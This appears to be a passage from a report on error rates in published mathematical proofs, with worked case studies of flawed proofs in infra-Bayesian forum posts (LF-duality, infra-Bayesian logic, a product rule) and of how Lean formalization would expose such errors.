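Lamport published these figures to correct his own mistake. For about ten years he had said in talks that a third of refereed mathematics papers might contain incorrect theorems, but his evidence covered papers with incorrect proofs or theorems. In Bergman's sample, 13% of the papers had incorrect results. Because the sample has only 84 papers, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 22%. All the papers were in ring theory, Bergman's own area. Lamport sees no reason to expect other fields to differ much, but he has no data from them.

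His category of incorrect results doesn't distinguish theorems with a missing hypothesis from false theorems, so the rate of false theorems in the sample could be well below 13%.

The formalization projects of 2025 and 2026 have not yet produced a better estimate of how often errors appear. *KAPPA* (2026), which describes a system that checks statistics papers in Lean, reports that it found every published error in three papers and raised no false alarms. This suggests that the system can find errors, but its developers chose those papers because corrections had already been published, so the test can't show how common errors are. The makers of *PaperFormalizer* tested their tool on three of their own papers. *EconCSLib* (2026), on a Lean library for economics and computation, describes a step in its author's own paper that seemed underspecified. It predicts that many papers will turn out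 to have such issues by some standards, but gives no rate.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a system that formalized all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, along with the lemmas they needed, for a total of 258 statements. Both papers were recent, and AI had helped discover both proofs, so this is mildly encouraging about new work, but two papers are far too few to estimate an error rate. The same experiment shows why unfinished formalizations are hard to count. Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours, and someone who had run only Aristotle might have wrongly suspected that the theorems were false.

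Larger error counts come from AI systems that read papers without formalizing them. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated referee on tens of thousands of mathematics papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) applied an AI checker to 2,500 published AI research papers and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most commonly in mathematics and formulas. A smaller share of papers had a mistake classed as potentially substantive.

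| What was checked | Checker | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 84 refereed papers in ring theory | One mathematician | 33% with an error, 13% with an incorrect result |
| Tens of thousands of mathematics papers | AI reader | Errors in 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field |
| 2,500 AI research papers | AI reader | A potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36%, depending on the venue |
| 775 numbered results in three textbooks | Lean, with statements written by AI | None false |

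The AI readers' figures could be too low or too high. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested such readers on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even after eight attempts per paper, the readers missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several problems per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may be real mistakes that the authors never noticed, but each would have to be checked.

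If the estimate Eberl gave Paulson and colleagues is roughly right, almost any substantial proof has at least one minor fault, so an error rate that included minor faults would be close to 100% and not very informative.

Older anecdotes also suggest that proofs are wrong more often than theorems, as in Lamport's sample. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* repeats Richard Hamming's report that Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, thought most new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were plainly wrong. It also retells Gian-Carlo Rota's story that Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers for publication. In Rota's account, she fixed every mistake without major changes to the theorems, except in one paper, which claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis. But Hilbert was one of the best mathematicians in history, and the essay calls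 its evidence anecdotal.

There is no reliable rate for either kind of serious error. The evidence is compatible with a one-third to one-half chance that a refereed research paper contains a step that is wrong in a way the author didn't intend. The chance that a stated result is incorrect might be anywhere from a few per cent to about 20%. For results in established textbooks, it is probably below 1%. These rough ranges come from samples that don't match one another, none of which includes forum posts.

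In *Reasons to be concerned*, Bernstein asks people who call proof errors rare how rare they are, and how often anyone has carefully checked the proofs. He has a plan to measure the error rate in one pool of papers and has begun carrying it out.

### How use makes a theorem reliable

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) offers an explanation for why mathematics isn't in much worse shape if a third of papers contain a wrong step. It argues that a proof gives mathematicians some confidence in a theorem, but that most of their confidence comes from what they do with the theorem afterwards.

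On their account, a mathematician with a new proof first tries it out on colleagues. If they find it interesting and believable, the author writes it up, and then referees and a wider readership examine it. Readers who accept the theorem restate it in their own terms, and some find other proofs. Gauss alone gave at least half a dozen of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders of square numbers, and mathematicians now know more than fifty. Others generalize the theorem or use it in a different field. Paul Cohen's method of forcing was so unfamiliar in 1964 that hardly anyone understood his proof, but the method became routine after others reinterpreted and generalized it.

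Each of these activities can expose a false theorem. Someone who keeps using a false theorem may eventually derive a consequence that contradicts something already known. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the American result.

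Using a theorem in later work is much less likely to expose a mistake in its proof if the theorem is true, because all its consequences are true as well. But such a mistake also does little damage. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it, and anyone who relied on the theorem in the meantime was relying on something true. So the social process is best at finding the errors that matter most, which helps explain how a body of theorems can be reliable even when some of the proofs are faulty.

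De Millo and colleagues used this argument against formal verification of computer programs. They thought nobody would read, discuss or reuse such verifications, and that fully automatic verifiers were out of the question, partly because formal proofs of mathematical theorems would be immensely long. Lean proofs are very long, and nobody will read all 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, but Lean's kernel can check them, and people and AI systems can build on the theorems they contain. The forecast was wrong for mathematics, but that doesn't undermine their account of how mathematicians ordinarily come to trust a theorem.

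That account defends unchecked proofs only for theorems people use. De Millo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year and adding that most of these are ignored and only a tiny fraction come to be believed by any sizable group. They expected messy theorems that depend on elaborate machinery, or that apply only to narrow classes of objects, to stay outside the process. Shape of Code's *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs* (2013) similarly argues that a complicated proof of a result that interests few people is unlikely to get the attention needed to check it thoroughly.

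Mathematicians who use a faulty result can also spread its error instead of catching it. In the first 51 of Bergman's reviews, Lamport counted eight papers with incorrect results, two of which were wrong because they relied on other incorrect papers in the sample. Brent's *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors* describes an error in a refereed journal that led at least one later author into further errors.

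The relevant number is therefore how many independent users a theorem has, meaning people who would each have had their own chance to notice if it were false. This excludes people who cite the theorem without working with it, and physicists who use the Higgs condition only where it happens to be correct. Ten people who learned a result from the same notes may all miss the same error, so they may offer little more protection than one.

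Suppose each user of a false theorem independently has a probability p of discovering that it is false. The chance that none of n users discovers this is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, that chance is 81% with two users, 35% with ten and about 0.5% with fifty. Nobody has measured p, and it must vary a great deal with the theorem and the user. Only a few readers were needed to expose the gap in Wiles's proof, because each of them was looking hard for a mistake. If a result has only one or two users, and they mostly trust its author, their use of it barely reduces the chance that it is wrong.

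## A theorem of infra-Bayesianism whose proof failed

Diffractor posted his proof of LF-duality for compact spaces in August 2020 and a more general version that December. In 2022 he reported that he had found the general proof to be broken, and he described a repair. The theorem matters because it connects two descriptions of an inframeasure, and the rest of infra-Bayesianism constantly switches between them. A few functions on the natural numbers are enough to show what went wrong.

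### Two descriptions of one hypothesis

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6. We can represent this knowledge as the set of all distributions in that range, or as a list of the worst-case expected payoff h(f) of every bet f. The worst-case expected payoff is 0.3 for a bet that pays 1 on heads and 0.4 for a bet that pays 1 on tails. These two numbers are enough to recover the set, because the first means that the chance of heads is at least 0.3 and the second means that the chance of heads is at most 0.6.

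LF-duality extends this to sets of a-measures on much larger spaces. Getting from the set to the values is easy. The set defines

h(f) = inf (m(f) + b),

where (m, b) runs over the set and inf stands for the infimum, the greatest number that is not above any of the values. Mathematicians call h a functional, since its inputs are themselves functions. Any h obtained this way is monotone, meaning that a bet that pays at least as much everywhere is worth at least as much. It is also concave: a mixture of two bets is worth at least the same mixture of their separate values, because Murphy has to choose one a-measure for the mixture but could choose a different one for each bet. Since b is never negative, h(0) is at least 0. And if no measure in the set has a total mass above 1, then h is 1-Lipschitz, so changing a bet by at most δ at every point changes its value by at most δ.

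Recovering a set from h is harder. The natural candidate is the set of all a-measures (m, b) with m(f) + b at least h(f) for every f. The worst-case value of m(f) + b over this set can't be lower than h(f), but it might be higher for some f, and the proof has to rule that out.

We can picture h as a smooth hill and each a-measure as a flat sheet lying on or above it. The theorem is true if, at every point of the hill, some sheet touches it or sheets come arbitrarily close. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about separating a convex region from a point outside it, gives each sheet as a continuous linear functional φ. This is a rule that assigns a number to every function and respects sums and multiples. The proof still has to show that φ(f) is the integral of f against some measure m.

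Both steps depend on a topology, which defines when functions converge to another function. Hahn–Banach requires certain sets to be open or closed, and the φ it produces is guaranteed to be continuous only in the chosen topology. The most familiar choice is the sup norm, under which fₙ converges to f when the largest gap between them shrinks to zero.

### From compact spaces to the natural numbers

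LessWrong's index *Infra-Bayesianism* dates *Basic Inframeasure Theory* to August 2020 and *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* to December 2020. The August post proves LF-duality for compact metric spaces. Theorem 4 goes from sets to functionals, and Theorem 5 goes back. A metric space is compact if every sequence of points in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, is compact, but the natural numbers are not, because no subsequence of 0, 1, 2, … converges.

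Compactness makes the last step of the proof immediate. By a classical theorem of Riesz, every sup-norm continuous linear functional on the continuous functions of a compact space is integration against a measure, possibly one with negative parts. In the picture above, monotonicity rules out the negative parts.

In December Diffractor moved to Polish spaces. A Polish space has a suitable notion of distance, contains the limits of all sequences that ought to converge, and has a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every other point. The natural numbers and the real line are examples. Part of the motivation was updating on evidence. After an observation, the agent cares about the points where the observation had a positive likelihood, and these form an open set, which often isn't compact. In the August theory, Diffractor had to add the edges of that set to make it compact.

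The December post defines an infradistribution as an inframeasure h scaled so that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Here h is a functional on the bounded continuous functions that is monotone, concave and Lipschitz for some constant, and has compact almost-support. Compact almost-support means that for every ε > 0 there is a compact set C such that whenever f and g agree on C, h(f) and h(g) differ by at most ε times the largest gap between f and g. Roughly, a function's values outside a large enough compact set have little effect on h. Theorem 1 of the post is the new LF-duality, which matches these functionals with certain sets of a-measures.

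Diffractor had changed the functions, the conditions and the way of enlarging a set of a-measures since the August proof, and he wrote that he had to prove the result anew. He also wrote that without compactness he would lose a lemma that many of his proofs relied on, and the fact that every continuous function on a compact metric space is uniformly continuous. He didn't list Riesz's theorem, which in the form above also needs compactness. The post's glossary gives the bounded continuous functions the sup norm.

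### The functional that broke the proof

In his 2022 post on topology, Diffractor wrote that he had been "kinda sloppy" with LF-duality. He had used the wrong topology on the bounded continuous functions, so the proof failed. He had not heard of the right topology at the time.

His counterexample is the functional that sends a bounded function f on the natural numbers to lim inf f(n), the lowest level to which f keeps returning or coming arbitrarily close. It is 0 for the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 5 for any sequence that converges to 5, whatever its earlier values. This functional is concave, monotone and 1-Lipschitz, and maps the zero function to 0. If those properties were enough for LF-duality, lim inf would be the worst case over some set of a-measures. Diffractor describes trying to identify that set and realising that something had gone very wrong.

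No such set exists. Let fₙ be 0 on the numbers from 0 to n and 1 on all later numbers, so that lim inf fₙ = 1 for every n. If lim inf were the infimum of m(f) + b over a set of a-measures, every (m, b) in the set would have to satisfy m(fₙ) + b ≥ 1 for every n. Here m(fₙ) is the mass that m gives to the numbers after n. The total mass of m is finite and is the sum of the masses of the individual numbers, so m(fₙ) shrinks to 0 as n grows. Therefore b is at least 1 for every a-measure in the set. For the zero function, m(f) + b is just b, so the infimum would be at least 1, but the lim inf of the zero function is 0.

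Under the sup norm, Hahn–Banach does supply a sheet that touches lim inf at the zero function, but the φ in that sheet isn't integration against an ordinary measure. It assigns mass 0 to each single number and mass 1 to all the numbers together. φ is finitely additive, meaning that the masses of finitely many separate sets add up correctly. A-measures have to be countably additive, and φ isn't, because the masses of the single numbers add up to 0 instead of 1.

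Diffractor had already come across these objects in the December post, where he considered extending the theory from continuous functions to the much wider class of measurable functions. He noted that LF-duality would then require finitely additive measures, gave an example on the natural numbers of how strange these can be, and set the extension aside. But every function on the natural numbers is continuous, so the bounded continuous functions and the bounded measurable functions there are the same. The extension he did adopt therefore already included the strange measures he wanted to avoid.

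The problem does not arise on compact spaces, because there is a limit point to hold the missing mass. Suppose we add a point ∞ to the natural numbers and allow only functions f whose values f(n) approach f(∞) as n grows. The enlarged space is compact, and lim inf f(n) equals f(∞), which is the expectation of f under the ordinary probability measure that puts all its mass on ∞. The theorems from August are therefore unaffected. They cover much of the decision theory, because the space of infinite histories is compact whenever an agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step.

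### How much of the December theorem was false

Diffractor later wrote that LF-duality for Polish spaces had been subtly wrong. His counterexample proves that the properties he checked for lim inf are not enough. But he introduced these as the easiest properties to check rather than the full list, and the December definition also required compact almost-support, which lim inf lacks. The compact subsets of the natural numbers are the finite ones. For any finite set C, choose n larger than every member of C. Then fₙ and the zero function agree on C and differ by at most 1 elsewhere, but their lim infs differ by 1, which is more than a small ε allows.

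So lim inf does not refute Theorem 1 as printed in December, and a short argument suggests that the theorem's difficult direction is true. Take a sheet with linear part φ that touches the hill h at some function f₀. For a given ε, let C be the compact set from the almost-support condition, and let g be any continuous function that is 0 on C and between 0 and 1 elsewhere. Moving from f₀ to f₀ − g lowers the sheet by φ(g). The hill touches the sheet at f₀ and lies under it everywhere, so h falls by at least φ(g). But f₀ and f₀ − g agree on C, so h can fall by at most ε. Hence φ(g) ≤ ε. So φ puts almost no weight outside C, and by a standard theorem of Daniell it is integration against a countably additive measure.

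If this argument is right, the December theorem had a repairable gap in its proof. The version that assumes only the four easy properties is a different statement, and it lacks a necessary hypothesis. Anyone who used the theorem in between and checked compact almost-support before applying LF-duality reached a true conclusion, but someone who remembered only "concave, monotone and Lipschitz" could have gone wrong with a functional as simple as lim inf.

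### The repair and the new definition

The repair uses an idea from domain theory, a branch of mathematics that uses ordered sets to study the meaning of computer programs. Domain theory's Scott topology, named after Dana Scott, describes approach from below. Diffractor needed a version for approach from above and called it the Antiscott topology. A family of functions is descending if, for any two members, some member lies below both. A monotone functional ψ is Antiscott-continuous exactly when, for every descending family with infimum f, the values of ψ on the family have infimum ψ(f).

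The repaired theorem concerns functionals that are concave, monotone and 1-Lipschitz and assign the zero function a value of at least 0. Such a functional is the worst case over a set of a-measures exactly when it is Antiscott-continuous. Lim inf fails this new condition on the same functions fₙ as before. They decrease to the zero function, but lim inf assigns 1 to every fₙ and 0 to the zero function.

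The condition is necessary because, if ψ is the worst case over a set of a-measures, ψ(fₙ) is at most m(fₙ) + b for each member (m, b) of the set. When the functions fₙ descend to f, m(fₙ) falls to m(f), so the limit of ψ(fₙ) is at most m(f) + b for every member, and therefore at most ψ(f). Proving that the condition is sufficient uses Hahn–Banach again, this time with the strict topology. A sequence of functions converges strictly when it converges uniformly on every compact set and a single bound holds for all the functions. The linear functionals that are continuous in this topology are exactly the countably additive measures, so the sheets come from countably additive measures without any further argument.

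On a compact space, the strict topology is the same as the sup-norm topology because the whole space is one of the compact sets. This is why Diffractor could prove the August theorems without having heard of the strict topology.

He then made strict continuity part of the definition. Since 2022, the definition has required an inframeasure on a Polish space to be a concave, monotone, 1-Lipschitz functional that assigns the zero function a value of at least 0 and is continuous in the strict topology. Strict continuity combines Antiscott-continuity, which guarantees that a set of a-measures exists, with Scott-continuity, which keeps the set from being too large. Diffractor also proved that, given the other conditions, strict continuity is equivalent to a weaker form of compact almost-support, in which the compact set may depend on how large the functions are.

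He presents this definition as replacing the one from December. The two don't cover the same functionals, as some examples on the natural numbers show:

| Functional | Worst case over a-measures? | December 2020 definition | 2022 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| lim inf f(n) | No | Excluded | Excluded |
| inf f(n) | Yes, over all distributions | Excluded | Excluded |
| inf (f(n) + n) | Yes | Excluded | Included |
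| min(f(0), 2f(0)) | Yes | Included | Excluded |

The functional inf f(n) represents total ignorance about which number will occur. It fails both definitions because its set of a-measures is too large. In the case of inf (f(n) + n), Murphy may choose any number n, but choosing n adds n to the value. If all the payoffs lie between −b and b, choosing a number above 2b never helps Murphy, so a finite set of numbers determines the value. The functional therefore satisfies the weaker condition from 2022. It fails the December condition, which allowed arbitrarily large payoffs for a fixed C. A bet that loses 10n at some n outside C, and is zero elsewhere, has a value of −9n, which is 90% of the largest loss, however large n is. The last functional in the table has a measure of mass 2, so it is Lipschitz but not 1-Lipschitz.

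Anyone who wants to carry a later theorem over from the old definition to the new one therefore has to recheck its proof. The repaired LF-duality still holds when payoffs and values are restricted to the range from 0 to 1, which suits a bounded utility function, but Diffractor didn't know whether the space of such inframeasures is itself Polish. He offered the 115 pages of proofs behind the 2022 results on request, so a reader of the post has to ask for them before checking the repair.

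Another part of the December post had a problem in its definition of distance. Diffractor had defined the distance between two infradistributions by comparing their values on every function f and dividing each difference by the largest of 1, the size of f and the steepness of f. In 2022 he replaced the size of f with its square. He wrote that the December theorems about distance were correct but not about the right thing.

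A space with two states, 0 and 1, a distance of 1 apart, shows what he meant. Let ψₙ(f) be the smaller of f(0) and f(1) + n, so that Murphy can move the world from state 0 to state 1 for a penalty of n. For any given f, once n is large enough, moving is no longer worthwhile and ψₙ(f) equals f(0). The functionals ψₙ should therefore approach the one that always returns f(0). Under the December distance they stay exactly 1 away from it, because for every n some f is so extreme that the penalty hardly matters. Under the 2022 distance they are 1/n away once n is at least 2. A proof assistant would have accepted the December theorems about the old distance, just as it would have accepted correct theorems about the plain sets of environments.

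### Where the proof would have stopped in Lean

Nobody appears to have tried to formalize the December proof. It is fairly safe to infer that doing so in Lean would have exposed the error, because Lean doesn't let a user skip the kind of step that was faulty.

Applying Hahn–Banach in Lean requires a space with a declared topology. Mathlib's bounded continuous functions carry the sup norm, which the December glossary also specifies, so the formalizer would probably have accepted it without question. Lean would then have supplied φ and a proof that φ is continuous in the sup norm. All of this is correct, and nothing would have looked suspicious yet.

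The formalizer would have run into trouble on the next line, where the proof needs a measure. A theorem that turns φ into a measure has to assume more than sup-norm continuity, for example that the space is compact. To build the measure by hand in Lean, the formalizer would have had to prove that φ(fₙ) tends to 0 whenever the functions fₙ decrease to 0 at every point. This is false for an arbitrary φ on the natural numbers, so the proof could not have been completed.

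A formalizer who had entered the full December definition could have closed the goal with compact almost-support, as above, and might have recorded the episode as one more missing detail. With only the easy properties entered, the formalizer would have been stuck until someone thought of lim inf or another counterexample. Lean would not have led either formalizer to the strict topology. Diffractor wrote that strict convergence had turned up in practically every proof as he worked through the theory.

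He also found the counterexample without a proof assistant, by applying the theorem to a familiar functional and trying to compute the answer. That test takes a few lines, and anyone could have run it in December 2020. Anyone machine-checking the proof would have had to confront the step, but he came across the problem more than a year later. Readers could still easily miss the correction, because LessWrong's index lists the December post but not the post with the repair, although it does list an April 2022 companion post that mentions the error.

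### Reading the repaired theorem literally

A formalizer working from the posts would also have to settle smaller questions. For example, one condition in the December definition requires the measures in a set to lie in a compact set of probability distributions. But the measures in an a-measure needn't have a total mass of 1, so Lean would reject the line as a type mismatch. Diffractor presumably meant a compact set of measures, and a reader would silently make the correction.

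The 2022 definition allows a functional that assigns ∞ to every function, which corresponds to the empty set of a-measures. It also requires every inframeasure to be 1-Lipschitz, and checking this condition for that functional means evaluating ∞ − ∞. A formal library has to assign a value to that expression or forbid it, so whether the functional satisfies the definition could depend on a convention the author never thought about.

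The definition of the Antiscott topology contains a more serious ambiguity, which the post doesn't mention. The definition refers to the infimum of a descending family in an ordered set, which here is the set of bounded continuous functions. On a literal reading, this infimum is the greatest continuous function below every member of the family. It can differ from the pointwise infimum, which is taken separately at each point.

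On the interval from 0 to 1, let gₙ(x) = max(0, 1 − nx). Each gₙ falls in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/n, then stays at 0. For any x > 0, gₙ(x) is 0 once n ≥ 1/x, so a continuous function that lies below all the gₙ can't be positive at any x > 0 and, by continuity, can't be positive at x = 0 either. The greatest such function is therefore the zero function. The pointwise infimum is different, since it is 1 at x = 0.

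The functional that sends f to f(0) is the expectation under the probability measure that puts all its mass on the point 0, so it ought to be one of the simplest inframeasures. It gives every gₙ the value 1 and the zero function the value 0, so on the literal reading it isn't Antiscott-continuous. The repaired LF-duality would then imply that no set of a-measures represents it, although a set with a single member does. The theorem would be false even on a compact space, where the original version was true.

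Taking the infimum pointwise removes the problem. The pointwise infimum of the gₙ isn't continuous, so the condition doesn't apply to them. By Dini's theorem, a descending family of continuous functions on a compact space converges uniformly to its pointwise infimum if that infimum is continuous. Every Lipschitz functional therefore satisfies the condition, as it should.

Diffractor almost certainly meant pointwise infima. His theorem that the Scott and Antiscott topologies together generate the strict topology also needs pointwise infima, because on the literal reading the gₙ would converge to the zero function even though each reaches 1. His worked example with lim inf doesn't help to decide between the two readings, which agree there because every function on the natural numbers is continuous.

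A careful reader could work all this out and move on. In Lean, the formalizer has to choose a reading before stating the theorem, and a general-purpose definition of the Scott topology, with the order reversed, would give the literal one. Lean would accept that definition. The formalizer would discover the problem only on reaching the easy half of the proof, which requires showing that the integrals of a descending family approach the integral of its infimum. This fails for the functions gₙ and the measure concentrated at 0, where the integrals are all 1.

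## Forum proof appendices: their readers and their corrections

Diffractor found the fault in LF-duality himself, while trying to use the theorem. Other mathematicians would help find faults in a well-known theorem, so it matters how many people read these proofs. LessWrong's index of infra-Bayesian posts gives some indication, because it lists each post's length and comment count.

### Who reads the proofs

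The original sequence of August 2020 consists of three main posts and five posts of proofs. In May 2026 the index gave reading times of 26, 14, 36, 46 and 31 minutes for the proof posts. That comes to just over two and a half hours, nearly twice as long as the main posts, and nobody had commented on any of them. Later proof posts had no comments either:

| Posts | Date | Minutes of reading | Comments |
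|---|---|---|---|
| Three main posts of the original sequence | August 2020 | 82 | 89 |
| Their five proof posts | August 2020 | 153 | 0 |
| Main post on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends the theory to agents inside the physical world they reason about | November 2021 | 42 | 24 |
| Its two proof posts | November 2021 | 46 | 0 |
| Four introductory posts by Brittany Gelb | May to December 2025 | 72 | 10 |
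| Their four proof sections | May to December 2025 | 24 | 0 |

The reading times reflect the length of the text, and someone who checked every step would need far longer.

A proof without comments may still have had careful readers. A reader who finds no errors has little to say, and one who finds an error may mention it under the main post or in a private message. A group also read through the proofs on a chat server, which would not appear in the index. But at least some of the questions under the main posts were about the purpose of the theory. One reader found the definitions hard to follow without knowing where they were heading, and asked what the theory made possible. The author replied that the formalism would probably become more elegant and that the basic results would hold up. Exchanges like this help readers, but they are unlikely to reveal that a proof uses the wrong topology.

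*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) reports that by 2022 people were calling the posts "quite a formidable body of work to chew through", and it provides exercises for readers who wanted to develop their own proofs. Others tried to make the theory easier to understand. LessWrong's index includes a beginner's video series, a $500 prize for explaining the theory in the language of game theory, and an advertisement for someone to help communicate it. Readers gave the advertisement 130 points and each of the five original proof posts 8 points.

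The forum user adamShimi, one of the more diligent early readers, posted a summary of the sequence in January 2021, after both authors had answered questions and commented on it. The summary doesn't explain every proof and result, partly because adamShimi, who had needed to go back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages, was not sure of understanding them all. For much of the technical material it considers only histories up to a fixed length, which leaves finitely many outcomes and turns a measure into a list of numbers. This is a sensible way to learn the theory, but every finite space is compact, so LF-duality holds there. Someone who works through only the finite case will never encounter lim inf. The December post, where the proof failed, came out while adamShimi was revising, and the summary doesn't cover it.

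Vanessa Kosoy commented on that summary. She also contributed ideas to a 2023 post on infra-Bayesian logic and read its drafts, and in 2025 she gave feedback on at least one of Gelb's proof sections. Such help improves a text, but readers who learn a theory from its authors, and then have those authors check what they write, may share the authors' blind spots.

The index also omits *Proofs Theorem 1*, a later post that reuses proofs from December 2020 where possible and comments on the differences. A fault in the older proofs could carry over. The failure of LF-duality probably doesn't affect the later post, which requires compact almost-support, because the December theorem appears to be true under that condition. Any other fault in a reused proof would be hard to spot, because a reader would have to follow the argument across both posts.

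The index doesn't list any post containing the 115 pages of proofs for the repair of LF-duality, so readers apparently still have to ask Diffractor for them.

### A logic without models

Forum authors often state how sure they are, which is less common in journals. In his post on topology, Diffractor left one claim about the space of inframeasures unproved and wrote that he was more than 95% sure of it. When Kosoy introduced infra-Bayesian logic, she was quite confident that the overall idea was sound but warned that there "might be holes and/or redundancies" in the definitions, which did turn out to have a hole.

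The logic is meant as a language for writing infra-Bayesian hypotheses. An agent could then give more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions, as some idealised Bayesian agents do. Each type in the language stands for a compact space, such as the possible states of the world. A predicate on that space is a set of measures with total mass at most 1. If a measure belongs to the set, so does every smaller measure. "And" means the intersection of two such sets. Kosoy required every operation in the language to be continuous, so that a small change in the inputs makes only a small change in the output.

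Intersection doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose the state can be any number from 0 to 1. The predicate "the state is exactly 1/n" is the set of measures that put all their mass on 1/n. As n grows, these sets approach the set for "the state is exactly 0". For every n, the two predicates contradict each other, so only the zero measure belongs to both sets. In the limit they become the same predicate, and their intersection contains every measure with all its mass on 0.

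With finitely many states, intersection is continuous. Given two measures that are close together, one from each set, we can take the smaller of their two masses at every state. The result is close to both measures, and it belongs to both sets because each set contains every measure smaller than one of its members. This construction can fail with infinitely many states. For large n, a unit mass on 1/n is close to a unit mass on 0, but taking the smaller mass at every state gives the zero measure, which is close to neither.

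Kosoy later acknowledged, in notes added to the definition, that "and" and "for all" are discontinuous except on finite sets, and that there are probably ways to fix this. Restricting the logic to a world with finitely many states would not make it work as defined, because the language also has predicates about predicates, which cause problems even in the smallest possible world.

A predicate on the type with a single element is a set of masses from 0 up to some maximum, so one number between 0 and 1 describes it. The space of these predicates is therefore an interval. The language has an "and" for predicates on that interval. This operation would have to be continuous, which the example above rules out. Every model has to interpret the operation, so the original definition has no models.

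Kosoy defined a sentence as following from a theory if it is true in every model of the theory. If there are no models, every sentence follows from every theory, including one that is always false.

Whether Lean would have exposed this depends on how the formalizer wrote the definitions. A natural choice is to define a model as a collection of spaces and functions that satisfy a list of conditions. Lean accepts such a definition without any proof that a model exists. Since there are no models, the formalizer could then prove that all models have any property, as with the polynomials whose coefficients all had to be odd. The problem would appear only when someone tried to construct a model. If the formalizer instead defined "and" directly as a continuous function, Lean would immediately require a proof of continuity, which the formalizer could not give.

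In 2023, participants in the alignment research programme SERI MATS tried to repair the logic. They replaced compact spaces with several other kinds of mathematical structure and found none that worked for the full language. They could not tell whether the obstacles were mostly technical or more fundamental. A restricted version works on finite sets, without predicates about predicates. It is enough for all the examples in their post but cannot express everything Kosoy had intended.

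This is an open problem in a proposal, so it is less serious than a false theorem that people rely on. Kosoy had warned readers about possible holes, and the correction appears in the definition, unlike the correction to LF-duality.

### A product rule with a missing hypothesis

In April 2022 Diffractor posted a collection of smaller results, which has no comments in LessWrong's index. One of the results is false as stated. It generalizes the familiar fact that the expected value of a product of independent random variables is the product of their expected values.

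Suppose an agent has one hypothesis about x and another about y, each a set of ordinary probability distributions. Diffractor defines their independent product as the set of joint distributions in which learning x leaves a distribution for y that the second hypothesis allows, and learning y leaves a distribution for x that the first allows. If ψ(f) is the worst-case expectation of a real-valued function f under the first hypothesis, and φ(g) is that of a real-valued function g under the second, then according to the theorem, the worst-case expectation of f(x)g(y) under the independent product is ψ(f)φ(g).

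Let y be the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and let g pay 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Let f equal −1 whatever x is. The product f(x)g(y) is a bet that loses 1 on heads, so its worst-case expectation is −0.6. But ψ(f) is −1 and φ(g) is 0.3, so the theorem gives −0.3. The theorem is wrong here because multiplying g by a negative number makes g's best case the worst case for the product, while the formula still uses g's worst case.

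The theorem becomes true if f and g are never negative. Given x, the expectation of g is at least φ(g). Multiplying by f(x) preserves this inequality because f(x) isn't negative, so the expectation of the product is at least φ(g) times the expectation of f. The expectation of f is at least ψ(f), so the expectation of the product is at least ψ(f)φ(g). If Murphy picks the worst distribution for each variable and makes them independent, the expectation of the product equals ψ(f)φ(g).

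The theorem has a missing hypothesis, as this report defines the term. Diffractor states it both for real-valued functions and for functions with values between 0 and 1, and only the real-valued version fails. He says elsewhere in the post that he prefers inframeasures for functions between 0 and 1, which may be why he overlooked negative values. Anyone who applied the rule to payoffs that include losses could get a wrong answer, as in the coin example.

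Lean would have rejected this proof. To multiply both sides of an inequality by f(x), a user has to prove that f(x) is not negative, and the theorem's assumptions don't imply this. The formalizer would probably have seen the missing condition within minutes, added it and finished the proof.

### Proofs written out a second time

Gelb's 2025 posts provide a different kind of check. The proof section published that August revisits two results from the original sequence in the simpler case where each hypothesis is a set of ordinary probability distributions.

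The first result is that an agent with a prior over such hypotheses has at least one optimal policy. It rests on a proposition whose original proof had three phases. Gelb turns the first phase into a separate lemma, proves the other two directly, and adds lemmas for facts that the original left unproved. The second result is that if some policy can learn every hypothesis in a list, then a policy that is optimal for a prior giving each hypothesis positive weight also learns them all. Gelb keeps one equation from the original proof, explains it in more detail, and replaces the rest.

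Gelb reports no errors in the two original proofs. This is better evidence that they are correct than hearing nothing from someone who had only read them, because writing a new proof requires understanding why the result is true. But it covers only two results, in a special case and on compact spaces, where the problem with LF-duality could not arise.

If we check the new proofs as literally as Lean would, we also find small faults. The most interesting one is in the proof about learning. A policy's regret under a hypothesis is how much worse it does than the best policy for that hypothesis. Let γ, a number below 1, measure how much the agent values the future. A family of policies, one for each γ, learns the hypotheses if its regret under each hypothesis tends to 0 as γ approaches 1.

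The proof assumes, for contradiction, that an optimal family fails to learn one of the hypotheses. It then moves a limit inside an infinite sum of regrets, citing the dominated convergence theorem with the constant 1 as the bound. The bound is correct, since no regret exceeds 1. But the theorem also requires each regret to have a limit, and a family that fails to learn might have a regret that keeps swinging between 0 and ½. This step would not compile in Lean without a proof that the limits exist, and they may not exist.

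The repair is easier than the original step and doesn't change the statement of the theorem. Regret is never negative, so the sum is always at least as large as its term for the hypothesis the family fails to learn. That term doesn't tend to 0, so neither does the sum, and there is no need to move any limit.

An earlier part of the same proof divides by 2N, where N is the index of a hypothesis far enough down the list, but nothing rules out N = 0. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, so the next line would require a regret below 0, which is impossible. Choosing a larger N fixes the error.

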